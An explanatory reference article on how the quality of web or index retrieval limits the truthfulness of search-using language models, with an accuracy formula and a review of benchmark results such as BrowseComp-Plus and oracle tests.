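# Retrieval quality and the truthfulness of AI models

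## What does it mean for retrieval to limit a model's truthfulness?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can get facts from two sources. One is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its training alone. The other is retrieval, in which software finds documents outside the model, using a web search engine or another index, and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. Many chatbots now use both and switch between them from question to question.

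Retrieval adds new ways for a model to be wrong. A search can miss the relevant page or return a false one. Even when it returns the right page, the model may misread it or never open it. These failures need different fixes, since a better search engine doesn't help a model that misreads the pages it finds. One hypothesis is that finding good documents is now the main difficulty, because current models read well enough once they have them. Testing this requires first defining "main" and what counts as having the documents.

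### One question, step by step

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, works through the full process of answering when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born.

The model first has to decide whether to search. According to the guide, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts. The birth date of a man who died in 2001 looks like an established fact, and a model could well answer from parametric knowledge, but in the example it searches anyway. Developers can write instructions that make searching more or less likely. This decision matters because a model that wrongly treats its knowledge as current never reaches the later steps.

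Claude then writes a query, "claude shannon birth date", which is all the search engine receives. Harder questions take more searches. Anthropic puts the usual number at one to three for a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things. Google's AI answers send out a batch of related queries at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the batch might include queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing them. In the most basic of three modes that Microsoft offers, the system does not write a query. It forwards the user's own words to the search tool and bases the answer on the top-ranked sources. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides when to search again or answer.

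The query runs against an index, a stored and analysed copy of part of the web. Google builds its index by crawling (downloading pages its software has discovered) and then working out what each page is about. Many pages are missing from the index because the site owner forbids crawling, the page is behind a login, or Google judges its quality low. No query can retrieve a page that isn't in the index. This also applies to Google's AI answers, which use the same index and ranking systems as its ordinary search. OpenAI lets developers choose between live access to the web and stored results only.

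Google ranks matching pages by its estimate of their relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors that can include the user's location, language and device. The retriever is the component that takes a query and returns such a ranked list, and the model normally gets only the top of the list.

The model may also receive less than a full page. A search engine typically shows a snippet, a brief extract of each page, and the model picks which pages to open. OpenAI's tool logs running a search, opening a page, and looking for a phrase within a page as separate actions, so a document can appear among the results and still go unread. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude also writes and runs a small program that filters out irrelevant results before their text reaches the model. This saves money, but a poorly written program could also remove the answer.

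In the Shannon example, the search returns the Wikipedia article, and Claude writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. It attaches a citation with a link and an extract of up to 150 characters. The extract in Anthropic's example gives Shannon's dates of birth and death and breaks off partway through a list of his professions, without mentioning Petoskey. The birthplace is correct, but a reader who checks only the extract can confirm only the birth date. Citations are also an incomplete record because a model often consults more pages than it cites, as OpenAI tells developers who want the complete list.

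The design goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a retriever to a text-writing model and gave the combination its name, often shortened to RAG. The system drew on Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The retriever turned each question into a list of numbers and fetched the passages whose own numbers matched it best, and the writing model composed an answer from the question and those passages. On a standard set of real search questions, the system got 44.5% exactly right, against 36.6% for the best memory-only model in the comparison. It could not choose what to search for. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 that ability through a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine. The model could issue a query, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage,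 and it then had to answer from the passages it had quoted. It learned this from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. Today's search tools let models do much the same things.

### An answer can be faithful and false

*WebGPT* also contains an example of how such a system goes wrong. The researchers tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite common misconceptions. One question is whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. The model replied that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues chose this answer to show the model quoting from an unreliable source. On that account, the error came from the page rather than from how the model read it.

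Truthfulness, groundedness and source credibility are separate properties. In later sections, truthfulness means whether what the model asserts is true, and the wish answer is not truthful in this sense. Groundedness is whether the source cited for a statement supports it, so an answer that accurately repeats its cited page is grounded even if the page is false. Source credibility is how likely a source is to be right, judging by its record, authorship and standards. That judgment can be wrong about a particular page, since a careful newspaper sometimes prints errors and an anonymous forum post may be correct.

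*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, notes that a response can be grounded but incorrect, when the source is wrong, or correct but ungrounded, when the claim is true but nothing in the supplied sources supports it. The Petoskey example comes close to the second case if we count only the extract that the reader sees.

Groundedness is the easiest of the three to measure, and that has shaped the field. A rater needs only the claim and the source, whereas judging whether an arbitrary claim is true can take an expert several hours. Nakano and colleagues had their raters rely on the references for this reason, but warned that the method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*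 (2025) scored four chat assistants on groundedness in any source and on groundedness in credible sources. The two scores differed for all four. Qwen Chat seldom cited a source that the study classed as non-credible, but in the answers where it did, about 60% of the factual statements rested on such sources. A model can therefore score high on groundedness and still make many false claims, and how many depends on which sources the retriever returns.

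### Binding constraints

Calling retrieval a "limit" borrows an idea from optimization, the mathematics of finding the best result that a set of restrictions allows. A restriction binds when the best available solution is right at its limit. If a bakery has plenty of flour but a small oven, the oven binds, because the bakery could make more bread with a larger oven but not with more flour.

Mathematicians also measure how tightly a constraint binds. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) defines the shadow price of a constraint as the change in the best result when the limit rises by one unit. If raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best achievable value from 8 to 10, the shadow price is 2. For small changes, it works like a derivative, giving the rate of improvement at the current point. Several constraints can bind at once, each with its own shadow price. For example, a bakery that has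 run out of both flour and oven space may need more of both to increase its output.

In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) applied the idea to poor countries. They objected to the long lists of reforms that advisers gave governments, and proposed starting with the constraints whose easing would directly do the most good. Two of their observations also apply to retrieval. First, the worst-looking defect may not matter most. Very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do a country almost no harm if hardly anyone there wants to invest, and a very bad search engine does little damage on questions the model can answer from memory. Second, constraints interact, so removing one distortion while others remain can help less than expected or even make things worse. Similarly, a search that returns more documents also makes it easier for the model to miss the relevant information.

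"Retrieval limits truthfulness" should mean that better retrieval, with everything else unchanged, would raise the share of true answers. "Retrieval is the main limit" should mean that better retrieval would raise that share more than better use of the retrieved evidence would. Either claim is about a particular system answering particular questions at a particular time, so it can be true of one chatbot and false of another.

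### The bookkeeping

The notation that follows is this reference's own, and later sections rely on it. Take a large set of factual questions.

- *r* is the chance that the search finds decisive evidence, meaning enough to settle the question.
- *u* is the chance of a right answer when it does.
- *c* is the chance of a right answer when it does not, by parametric knowledge, inference or luck.

Accuracy, the share of questions that the system gets right, is then

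accuracy = *ru* + (1 − *r*)*c*

Perfect retrieval would raise *r* to 1 and accuracy to *u*, a gain of (1 − *r*)(*u* − *c*). Perfect use of evidence would raise *u* to 1 without changing *r*, a gain of *r*(1 − *u*). Retrieval is therefore the larger limit when *r* is below (*u* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Suppose a system finds decisive evidence 60% of the time, answers correctly in 90% of those cases, and gets 20% right otherwise. Accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Perfect retrieval would add 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and perfect use of evidence 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The threshold is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and 0.6 is well below it, so retrieval is the larger limit by a wide margin. The answer changes quickly with the inputs, though:

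| Case | *r* | *u* | *c* | Accuracy | Gain from perfect retrieval | Gain from perfect use | Threshold for *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.875 |
| Same system, better search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.875 |
| Weaker reader | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model that knows more | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

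A model that knows more has less to gain from search because it would have answered many of the questions correctly without it. If search keeps improving, it eventually limits truthfulness less than the model does, even if the model stays the same.

In the worked example, the marginal gains from improving retrieval and reading are much closer than the total gains. One extra percentage point of *r* adds *u* − *c*, or 0.7 points of accuracy, and one extra point of *u* adds *r*, or 0.6 points. Retrieval has a far larger total gain because it has 40 points left to improve, while the model's reading has only 10. The marginal gains, along with the costs, are the better guide for choosing between two modest upgrades, while the total gains better show where the errors come from. The two total gains sum to 0.34, but the system falls 0.38 short of perfect accuracy. The remaining 0.04 is (1 − *r*)(1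 − *u*), the share of questions where the search fails and the model would have misused the evidence even if it had been found, so only fixing both would help.

All this assumes that the evidence found is true. If it may be false, whether by honest error or because somebody planted it, *r* has to mean the chance of finding a page that appears to settle the question. Let *t* be the share of those pages that are true, and *s* the chance that the model answers correctly despite a false one. Then *tu* + (1 − *t*)*s* replaces *u*. With *t* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.1, the 0.9 in the worked example drops to 0.74 and accuracy falls from 0.62 to 0.524. Retrieval could then improve in two ways. Finding an apparently decisive page every time would add 0.216 to accuracy, while finding only true ones, no more often than before, would add 0.096.

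False sources can make a model less accurate with search than without it. This happens when *tu* + (1 − *t*)*s* falls below *c*, and models that know more are at greater risk. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly unaided, 90% after reading true pages and 30% after reading false ones will do worse by searching unless at least two thirds of the pages it finds are true.

### Where the formula can mislead

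The riskiest assumption is that *u* stays the same as *r* rises. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral, a small open model of the time, increasing numbers of Wikipedia passages per question and measured the percentage of expected short answers that appeared in its text. They also measured recall, the share of the relevant documents that the search found. Going from 20 passages to 100 raised recall from 0.49 to 0.69, but the percentage of expected answers in Mistral's text fell from 38.1% to 32.8%.

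Their figures allow a rough check of the formula. Mistral scored 27.3 with no documents, which can stand in for *c*, and 50.7 with only the relevant ones, which can stand in for *u*. With recall in place of *r*, the formula gives 38.8 for 20 passages, close to the real score. For 100 passages it gives 43.5, more than ten points too high. Some of the agreement at 20 is probably luck, because each question had five relevant passages and recall is related to *r* but not identical to it. The error at 100 is too large for that mismatch to explain. The extra passages diluted the evidence and lowered *u*. Newer models may handle long inputs much better, but each one needs to be tested.

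Searches tend to fail on obscure questions, which are also the ones a model knows least about, so *c* is probably lower than the model's overall score without documents. Lewis and colleagues measured something close to *c* when they found that their system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The memory-only models in their comparison scored about 35% across all questions. These were different models, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the expected direction. A similar selection effect applies to *u* if the documents that only a better search would find belong to harder questions.

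"Found" is also a simplification, because many questions need several documents, and a search agent may need one page only because it leads to the next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) compared how useful each document was to a model reading it in isolation with how much a search agent's result depended on it. Over 23,322 observations from 1,000 questions, the correlation was −0.026, effectively zero. About a third of the documents the agent read affected the result but looked worthless in isolation. They seem to have done so by supplying names that the agent used in its next query. That fraction deserves some caution, since only 3.3% of documents scored above zero in isolation, so almost any document that mattered to the agent would have looked worthless by that measure. Still, a page can be indispensable without containing any part of the answer, which a single *r* does not capture.

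Lastly, accuracy is not quite the same as truthfulness. The formula counts a refusal as a miss, but a model that declines to answer has said nothing false. *WebGPT* illustrates the gap, with answers to TruthfulQA that were true 75% of the time but both true and informative only 54% of the time. Saying "I don't know" whenever a search returns nothing will bring a model's *c* close to zero but may make the model more truthful.

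### Four ways to test the claim

None of these quantities is visible from outside, and researchers get at them in four ways.

Researchers can also run an oracle test, which gives the model gold documents, meaning documents from which the correct answer can be derived. This forces *r* to 1, so accuracy equals *u*, and subtracting the system's ordinary accuracy gives the gain from perfect retrieval. A run with no documents adds an estimate of *c*. The test's weakness is that gold documents are cleaner than anything a real search returns, so the measured gain includes the effect of removing distractions as well as the effect of supplying missing evidence. *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long illustrated documents, avoids this problem by looking separately at the questions where the top three retrieved pages included every gold page. For GPT-5.4, missed pages explained 5.1 points of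 the 8.0-point gap between its score with gold pages and its score with retrieved ones.

They can also change the retriever and keep the model. This measures the gain from an available improvement, whereas an oracle test measures a ceiling that no search engine will reach. In the worked example, raising *r* from 0.6 to 0.7 should add 7 points. A smaller gain would suggest that *u* had fallen, or that the model had already been compensating for the weak engine by searching more often. A search agent can compensate this way because it writes its own queries. Its *r* therefore depends on both the model and the engine, and changing the engine tests only the engine's contribution.

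They can change the model and keep the retriever. A stronger model is likely to shift *u*, *c* and *s* together, and *r* too if it writes better queries, so it is hard to tell from a before-and-after comparison which one changed. Giving every model the same fixed documents isolates how well each model uses them. Letting each model run its own searches then shows how much difference better queries make.

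Researchers can also classify the errors by checking what the model retrieved in each failed search. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) formally defines a wrong answer as a retrieval gap if the agent retrieved no gold document, and as a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. The study then divides each category by how far the search got. A retrieval gap may mean that the agent never reached the right subject, or that it found related evidence but missed the gold documents. A utilization gap may mean that the agent had every gold document and still failed, or that it had only some of them. This last case makes the definition debatable, because an agent that finds only one of two necessary documents is counted as having a utilization gap, though perhaps nobody could have answered from what it retrieved.

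Counting the errors that follow a failed search also overstates how many better retrieval would fix. In the worked example, 38 of every 100 answers are wrong, and 32 of those come from questions where the search found no decisive evidence. Perfect retrieval would correct 28 of those 32. The model would get the other four wrong even with the evidence.

Whether an error counts as a retrieval gap also depends on whether a page counts as found when it appears in the search results or only when the model opens it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents questions with a wrong hint attached and recorded both events. Ten runs of the model Qwen3.5 ended in the hinted wrong answer. The gold page had appeared in the results in eight of those runs, and the agent had opened it in three. Most of these errors are therefore utilization gaps if appearing in the results is enough,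 but retrieval gaps if the agent must open the page, although snippets and other pages may have carried some of the same evidence. The definition makes no difference for a second model, Nemotron, because the gold page did not appear in the results in any of the 21 runs that ended in the hinted answer.

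## How much more accurate are answers when the model gets better documents?

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that combines the oracle test, the change of retriever and the change of model, while keeping the questions and documents fixed. It provides the most direct evidence for the claim that retrieval is the main limit, but it also shows how that claim can be wrong.

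### The questions and the store

BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025 and designed to be hard to research but easy to mark. One question asks for the name of a learning institution, given clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The original test runs on the live web, where pages and rankings keep changing and outsiders cannot see why a search engine returned a page. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a collection of 100,195 documents.

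To build it, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked for web pages supporting every clue. The model produced nothing usable for 124 questions, and the team could not download all the pages for another 137. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue, spent at least 20 minutes looking for any missing evidence, and kept only the 830 questions that a person could fully answer from the documents.

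Each BrowseComp-Plus question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support its clues, and 2.9 of these are gold documents. The benchmark's creators added about 76 decoys per question by splitting the question into simpler queries and collecting the pages Google returned. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* uses only BrowseComp-Plus because the researchers found no other public benchmark of this kind that labels evidence and gold documents.

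### Two kinds of retriever

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, matches words. For each word in the query, it adds the following to a document's score:

weight × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length divided by the average length, and the weight is higher for rare words. The setting *k* controls how much repetition counts, and *b* controls how heavily the formula penalizes long documents. A page that says "physician" but never "doctor" scores zero for the query word "doctor".

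An embedding retriever, like the one in Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system, can make that connection because it compares texts as lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Chen and colleagues used whole questions as queries, the top five results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best embedding retriever in the study, contained 14.5% of the evidence documents, compared with 1.2% for BM25.

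In the main experiment, the models worked as search agents, and each search returned the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each of five documents. Recall in this table is the share of evidence documents returned by at least one search.

| Model | Retriever | Accuracy | Recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Embedding | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
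| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | Embedding | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| o3 | BM25 | 49.3% | 56.6% | 25.9 |
| o3 | Embedding | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Embedding | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Embedding | 10.4% | 7.8% | 0.9 |

Every model was more accurate with the embedding retriever than with BM25. The gain was 20.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 14.2 for GPT-5. But switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 made a larger difference, adding 41.3 points with BM25 and 34.7 with the embedding retriever. GPT-5 with BM25 beat GPT-4.1 with the embedding retriever by about 20 points.

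How much a better model helps depends a lot on which models are compared. Going from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is a large upgrade, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not. Going from o3 to GPT-5, which both reason, added only 6.6 points with either retriever, while the better retriever added more than twice that for each of these two models. Model and retriever upgrades can't be measured in a common unit, so we can't tell from these figures which matters more in general.

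### The model's share in finding things

GPT-5 also found much more of the evidence than GPT-4.1 did. With BM25, recall was 61.7% for GPT-5 and 16.4% for GPT-4.1, and switching GPT-4.1 to the better embedding retriever only raised its recall to 36.9%. Accuracy divided by recall was between 0.89 and 0.96 for both models with either retriever. This is only a rough measure, but it suggests most of GPT-5's advantage came from searching better rather than reading better. Claude Opus 4 is a counterexample, because with the embedding retriever it found 51% of the evidence, compared with GPT-4.1's 37%, but the two scored about the same.

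The clearest evidence that *r* depends on the model comes from gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI that users can set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. With the embedding retriever, raising the smaller model's effort from low to high increased its searches per question from 1.9 to 23.9, its recall from 17.4% to 49.3% and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. The larger model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 42.9%. Only how long the model worked changed between the low and high runs, not the index or the model's parametric knowledge. Both models were also more accurate at high effort with BM25 (21.1% and 28.7%) than at low effort with the embedding retriever.

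Some of a strong model's success at searching may still come from what it already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the information behind agents' queries on BrowseComp-Plus. For every model traced, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. A model that already suspects the answer can search for it by name, which is far easier than searching from the clues.

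Letting the model open whole documents also improved accuracy, if the model used the option. GPT-4.1 opened 1.85 documents per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions, and its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 11.7%.

### What follows from the oracle result

When Chen and colleagues put all the evidence documents in the input, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, which is 58 and 73 points higher than with the embedding retriever. In the notation of the first section, *u* is 0.935 for GPT-4.1, so perfect use of the evidence it found could have added at most 6.5 points. For these two models on these questions, missing evidence clearly lowered accuracy more than misread evidence did.

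A better search engine would not necessarily recover the 58 or 73 points. Qwen3-32B ran fewer than one search per question despite instructions to search, and a better engine can't help when the model doesn't search. When given the evidence, it trailed GPT-4.1 by 10 points, about six of which came from 50 questions whose documents were too long for its input. When both models had to search, it trailed by 25 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the model's difficulty in combining reasoning with searching.

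Like any oracle test, this one removes distractions as well as the work of finding. It also removes three other difficulties:

- The agents normally saw only the start of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document had the answer in its first 512 tokens. Opening whole documents recovered about 8 of GPT-4.1's 58 points with the same retriever.
- The evidence documents arrive together, so the model never has to work out one clue before it knows what to look for next.
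- People have checked the evidence. In the first section's terms *t* is close to 1, which nobody can assume of a page found on the open web.

The team dropped 436 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, mostly because it could not collect or verify the evidence. The oracle scores therefore apply only to questions that can be answered from the available documents. Even perfect retrieval would not help with a question that no document answers.

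### Irrelevant documents and less exact search

Chen and colleagues did not separately test how much of the oracle gain comes from removing decoys, but Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues measured the effect of decoys in a simpler setting in *Rethinking Relevance* (2024). They gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model, the gold document for each of a set of real search questions, then added distractors, which were pages that the retriever ranked highly but that lacked the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a distractor might describe his wife's horse. Accuracy was 56.4% with the gold document alone, 42.8% with one distractor and 37.8% with eighteen. The model always had the right page, so the whole loss was in *u*.

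Cuconasu and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that adding random documents could improve accuracy. When the model received four retrieved documents, with no guarantee that a gold one was among them, it answered 18.7% of questions correctly. Adding fifteen random Wikipedia documents raised that to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that random text somehow helps the model focus on the right information.

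Leto and colleagues did not find the same benefit when they tested Mistral on a different set of questions. Adding documents to the gold ones lowered accuracy, whether the added documents were close to the question's subject or far from it. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement. The benefit of random text looks too unreliable to depend on. The harm from distractors has more support, though both studies used small models that are now old.

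Decoys can also sharply reduce the accuracy of newer models. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every evidence document from the BrowseComp-Plus store, leaving only unhelpful pages, and let six recent models search it. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. On average, the models solved 26.1% of questions without search and 6.2% with it. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. Some of the lost answers may have become refusals rather than false statements, but a run with no documents can still greatly overestimate *c*, the accuracy after a failed search.

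A retriever can, however, miss many of the documents closest to a query without much effect on the answers, as long as it still finds the evidence. Comparing a query with every document in a large store is slow, so many systems use approximate search, which checks only some of the documents and misses some of the closest matches. Leto and colleagues set theirs to find 70% of the ten closest. The share of gold documents in the results dropped by only about three points (from 38.7% to 36.1% on one question set and from 27.8% to 24.5% on another), and the answers got only slightly worse. Removing gold documents directly reduced accuracy much more. Accuracy rose sharply with the first gold document and levelled off once about half of them were present.

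### Scores in 2026

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) found that BM25 did poorly in the original study partly because of its settings. The default value of *k*, 0.9, suits short texts. At that value, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count only 1.7 times as much as one. But BrowseComp-Plus documents average over 5,000 words, and a single mention in a text that long means little. With *k* set to 25, ten occurrences count 7.4 times as much as one. Making that change and raising *b* from 0.4 to 1 increased GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on 100 questions. The search agent and the kind of retriever stayed the same, so this large gain came from better retrieval alone. It might be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose the settings using questions from the benchmark.

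They also let the agent page through as many as 1,000 results per search instead of five. With both changes, GPT-5 reached 74.6% accuracy using BM25, slightly above the 73.0% that the original run with the embedding retriever scored under their judge. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. Longer result lists helped only up to a point. For GPT-5.4, going from five results to 1,000 raised the share of evidence documents that appeared somewhere in the list from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the agent never looked at extracts from more than 75% of the evidence documents.

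By November 2026, there was little left to gain on this benchmark. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) scored 94.9% with GPT-5.4, the best result they knew of. This is higher than GPT-4.1's oracle score, although a newer model would probably score higher on the oracle test too. The paper introduces a harness, the software that runs a model's searches and controls what text the model receives. It searches long passages but returns only the part of each that best matches the query. The model can then request the surrounding text, and the harness replaces any extract the model has already seen with a short reference. Two other harnesses using the same model and index scored 84.7% and 91.5%.

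A breakdown with a smaller model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, shows where the gains came from. It scored 4.6% without tools and 62.6% with plain passage retrieval. Re-ranking the passages and cutting them to the best-matching parts raised the score to 70.8%. Adding an option to expand extracts and removing repeats raised it to 80.1%, without changing how the system ranked documents in a new search. The last nine points could count as better retrieval or better use of evidence, depending partly on how those terms are defined.

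The small store makes the task easier than it would be on the web. With the same harness, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% on 232 questions over 6 million Wikipedia articles, where its recall was 58%, and 68.4% on 57 questions over a store of 553 million documents. The questions differ, so store size may not be the only cause of the gap. Chen and colleagues kept the questions the same and enlarged their store to 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, probably because the larger collection gave BM25 better estimates of which words are rare. The embedding retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The test used only two weak models, but the result suggests that retriever comparisons on the small store may not carry over to large ones. Models can also score high on the open web. Steel.dev, which tracks published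 results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% on the original BrowseComp in July 2026.

### Search on and off

How much search helps also depends on how much the model already knows. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, tested three models with and without BM25 search over the same 553 million documents, using 423 questions from four benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of short factual questions that join two or more facts. Total Recall QA often asks for a count or another calculation over many pages, and DeepSearchQA often asks for a complete list. The other 80 questions come from BrowseComp-Plus. Each cell gives accuracy without search, then with it.

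| Questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (204) | 89.7% → 94.6% | 36.8% → 65.7% | 27.5% → 70.1% |
| Total Recall QA (68) | 86.8% → 94.1% | 50.0% → 66.2% | 39.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSearchQA (71) | 70.4% → 90.1% | 23.9% → 38.0% | 12.7% → 39.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (80) | 52.5% → 85.0% | 16.3% → 27.5% | 5.0% → 16.3% |

On the short HotpotQA questions, search added 5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 43 for Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest of the three models. Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol without search beat both smaller models with search on every question set. Retrieval was most clearly not the limiting factor on Total Recall QA, where the two smaller models retrieved support for more of the reasoning steps than GPT-6.1 Sol (83% and 86%, against 80%) but gave far fewer correct answers.

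GPT-6.1 Sol got 34 of the 423 questions wrong with search, but it answered 32 of those correctly in an oracle test, when Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues supplied the relevant documents. As they note, the test can't show whether the model had failed to find the evidence or had found it and misused it. They also reran only the failures, and the model would probably have gotten some of those right by chance on a second attempt with ordinary search.

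Search matters most for facts too recent or obscure for a model to have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 new questions, each depending on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. All the models tested scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on the original BrowseComp. People using ordinary web search solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research. The models probably scored lower mostly because they couldn't draw on knowledge from training, which had given them both answers and ideas for what to search for.

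## When a search fails, is the search engine or the model at fault?

A search agent that never finds the right page may have a weak search engine, or it may have written weak queries. One way to separate these causes is to give several agents the same engine and compare what they find. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, published in August 2026, does this with six open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

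### Six agents, one search engine

Each agent attempted the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Each search returned the opening text of five documents, ranked by an embedding retriever, and the agent could open any document in full. Runs lasted up to 128 turns or 150 minutes. The researchers counted a run without an answer as an error.

| Model | Accuracy | Gold recall | Runs with no answer | Median searches |
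|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 |

Gold recall is the average share of a question's gold documents that appeared in the agent's results. Across agents, it rises almost in step with accuracy, but the number of searches does not. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent, searched least, and gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate, searched most.

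For five of the agents, 51.6% to 64.1% of errors were retrieval gaps, in which no gold document appeared in the results. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with utilization gaps making up 52.0% of its errors. Most of the retrieval gaps (55% to 67%, depending on the agent) were complete misses, in which the agent found no document supporting even one of the clues.

This pattern could arise because some questions are harder both to research and to answer. The researchers therefore looked at the 366 questions for which some agents found a gold document and others did not. Agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Question difficulty can't explain that difference, though the agents that found the evidence were probably also better readers on average.

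### Putting the rates into the formula

In the first section's notation, these rates give an accuracy of *u* = 0.738 with decisive evidence and *c* = 0.022 without it. The threshold is therefore (0.738 − 0.022)/(1 − 0.022), or about 0.73. Retrieval limits an agent's accuracy more than its use of the evidence does if it finds evidence for fewer than about 73% of questions, and less if it finds evidence for more. The six agents found at least one gold document for 59.6% to 86.0% of the questions, so the threshold falls inside their range.

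However, both rates come from a subset of 366 questions that excludes those where every agent found gold evidence, which were probably easier, and those where none did, which were probably harder. The rates also pool six models that differ in how well they read.

A rough calculation for single agents shows a more even balance between the limits from retrieval and from use of evidence. The agent at the bottom of the range, gpt-oss-120b, found gold evidence for 59.6% of questions and answered 38.0% correctly. If its *c* was also 0.022, its *u* must have been about 0.62. Perfect retrieval would then have added 24 points, and perfect use of evidence 22. The agent that found gold evidence for 86.0% of questions must be GLM 5.1, because all the others had too many retrieval gaps to reach that figure. Its *u* is about 0.86, and either improvement would have added about 12 points. Both agents had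 more retrieval gaps than utilization gaps, but neither limit is clearly larger, because each model would have misused some of the missing evidence even if it had found it.

Unfinished runs count as errors, but an agent that gives no answer has said nothing false. Among errors where the agent gave an answer, the share of retrieval gaps drops from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6 and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. These figures imply that more than 60% of each agent's unfinished runs had found no gold document. When their searches failed, these two agents often reached a limit instead of guessing, and most of their false answers came after they had found gold evidence.

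### The reading ceiling and the open web

The researchers also ran an oracle test, in which they gave the evidence documents to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, 13.4 points more than GLM 5.1 and 49.5 points more than gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o was not one of the search agents, so these gaps reflect both how well the agents searched and how well each model read the documents. The 87.5% is a ceiling only for GPT-4o, since GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% in the benchmark's original oracle test.

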